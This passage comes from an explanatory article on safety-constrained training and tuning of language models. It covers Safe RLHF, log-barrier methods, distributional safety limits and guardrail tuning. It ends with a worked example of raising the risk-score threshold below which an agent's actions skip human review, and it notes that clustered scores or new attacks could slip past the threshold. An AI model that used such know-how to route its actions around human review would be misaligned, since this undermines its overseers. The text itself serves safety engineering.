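Researchers often apply the same kind of limit to language models. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats generating text as a Markov decision process in which each action is the next token, and limits the expected cost. Safe RLHF is the best-known training method of this type. In ordinary RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare responses and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harmlessness and requires the average harmlessness to reach a set level.

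A common way to train such a model is to maximise helpfulness minus λ times harm, where λ is a penalty weight. The program raises λ when the current version breaks the limit on harm and lowers it when harm is below the limit. Since λ rises only after a violation, versions in the middle of training can break the limit even if the final one satisfies it. SafeOpt's requirement is stricter because it covers every trial.

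Chen and colleagues apply that stricter requirement to language models with a log barrier. For helpfulness V_r, harmlessness scores V_i and minimum levels b_i, their algorithm maximises

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta \sum_i \ln\left(V_i(\theta) - b_i\right).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin V_i − b_i approaches zero, so the barrier pushes the search away from the limit with a strength of η divided by the margin. With η = 0.1, the strength is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.05.

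The algorithm can't measure the true margin directly, so it calculates a lower confidence bound from judges' decisions about whether responses are acceptable. It uses a lower bound because underestimating the margin only makes the push stronger. To find a direction of improvement, it makes small random changes to the parameters, and judges compare the responses before and after. It then takes a step small enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

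If the assumptions hold, this method keeps every version safe with high probability, including the randomly altered ones. The starting version must be safe, the averages must change smoothly with the parameters at known maximum rates, and near the limits there must always be a direction that moves away from every limit at risk of being crossed. The smoothness conditions replace the kernel and B, but they are also hard to check for a large network.

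In the experiment, the team trained only an eight-parameter adapter for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights. They used scores from two other models in place of human judgments. The comparison method, ZPGPD-HF, adjusts a penalty on harm as described above.

| Method | Versions that broke the limit | Worst safety margin | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | None | +0.025 | 2.74 |
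| Price on harm | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so the log barrier achieved about 64% of the other method's gain. With training for helpfulness alone, the margin fell to about −0.9. These are estimates from three runs, in which a scoring model measured harm.

With 256 simulated judges per question, a full run of 300 rounds would need about 157 million answers, far more than people could realistically supply. In the team's theory, part of the required number also grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so going from 8 to 80 would multiply that part by 100,000. The algorithm estimates everything afresh in each round. A Gaussian process could reuse the results from earlier versions, and with eight parameters it might need far fewer answers. But it would need a kernel and a norm bound for the adapter, and nobody has shown how to justify either.

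A limit on average harm also doesn't control how the harm is distributed. A limit of 0.01 allows a harm of 0.01 in every response, or a harm of 1 in every hundredth response. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead limits the probability that fine-tuning makes a model less safe than a reference model, and corrects each training step to respect that limit. Across three models and three tasks with harmful training data, harm was at or near the lowest level in almost every comparison, with a modest loss of accuracy. The method needs a separate safety data set and roughly doubles the time per step. It checks how well the model predicts fixed example answers rather than what the model writes, so it could miss a new kind of harmful response.

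### A few settings around a fixed model

SafeOpt would fit language models most naturally if the model stayed fixed and the search covered only a few settings around it. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) treats the choice of system prompts and content filters as a hyperparameter optimisation problem, which helps product teams that cannot change a model's weights. Abdulkadir used public models and data sets, so bad outputs harmed no users and the search didn't have to be safe.

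Exploration would have to be safe for an agent on a live system. Suppose software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1, and the agent may take the action without approval if its score is below a threshold. A threshold of 0 sends every action to a person, so it is a natural choice for the known-safe setting that SafeOpt starts from. The team wants to raise the threshold so that people review fewer actions, while keeping the share of tasks with a harmful error below 1%.

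At a threshold of 0.20, the team observes 10 harmful errors in 2,000 tasks, a rate of 0.5%. Two standard deviations are about 0.32 percentage points, so the upper end of the interval is 0.82%, which is 0.18 points below the 1% limit. If the rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points per unit of threshold, the team can raise the threshold by about 0.037, so it can next try 0.23.

This problem has one dimension, a plausible safe seed, a measurable error rate and a need for caution. The weak point is the assumed limit on how steeply the error rate can change with the threshold. If most routine payments score 0.22, moving the threshold past that value would release all of them at once, and the error rate could jump. The team can check the scores of past actions for such clusters before it raises the threshold, but that check wouldn't reveal a new kind of attack, which could raise the error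 rate at a setting the algorithm has already certified as safe.
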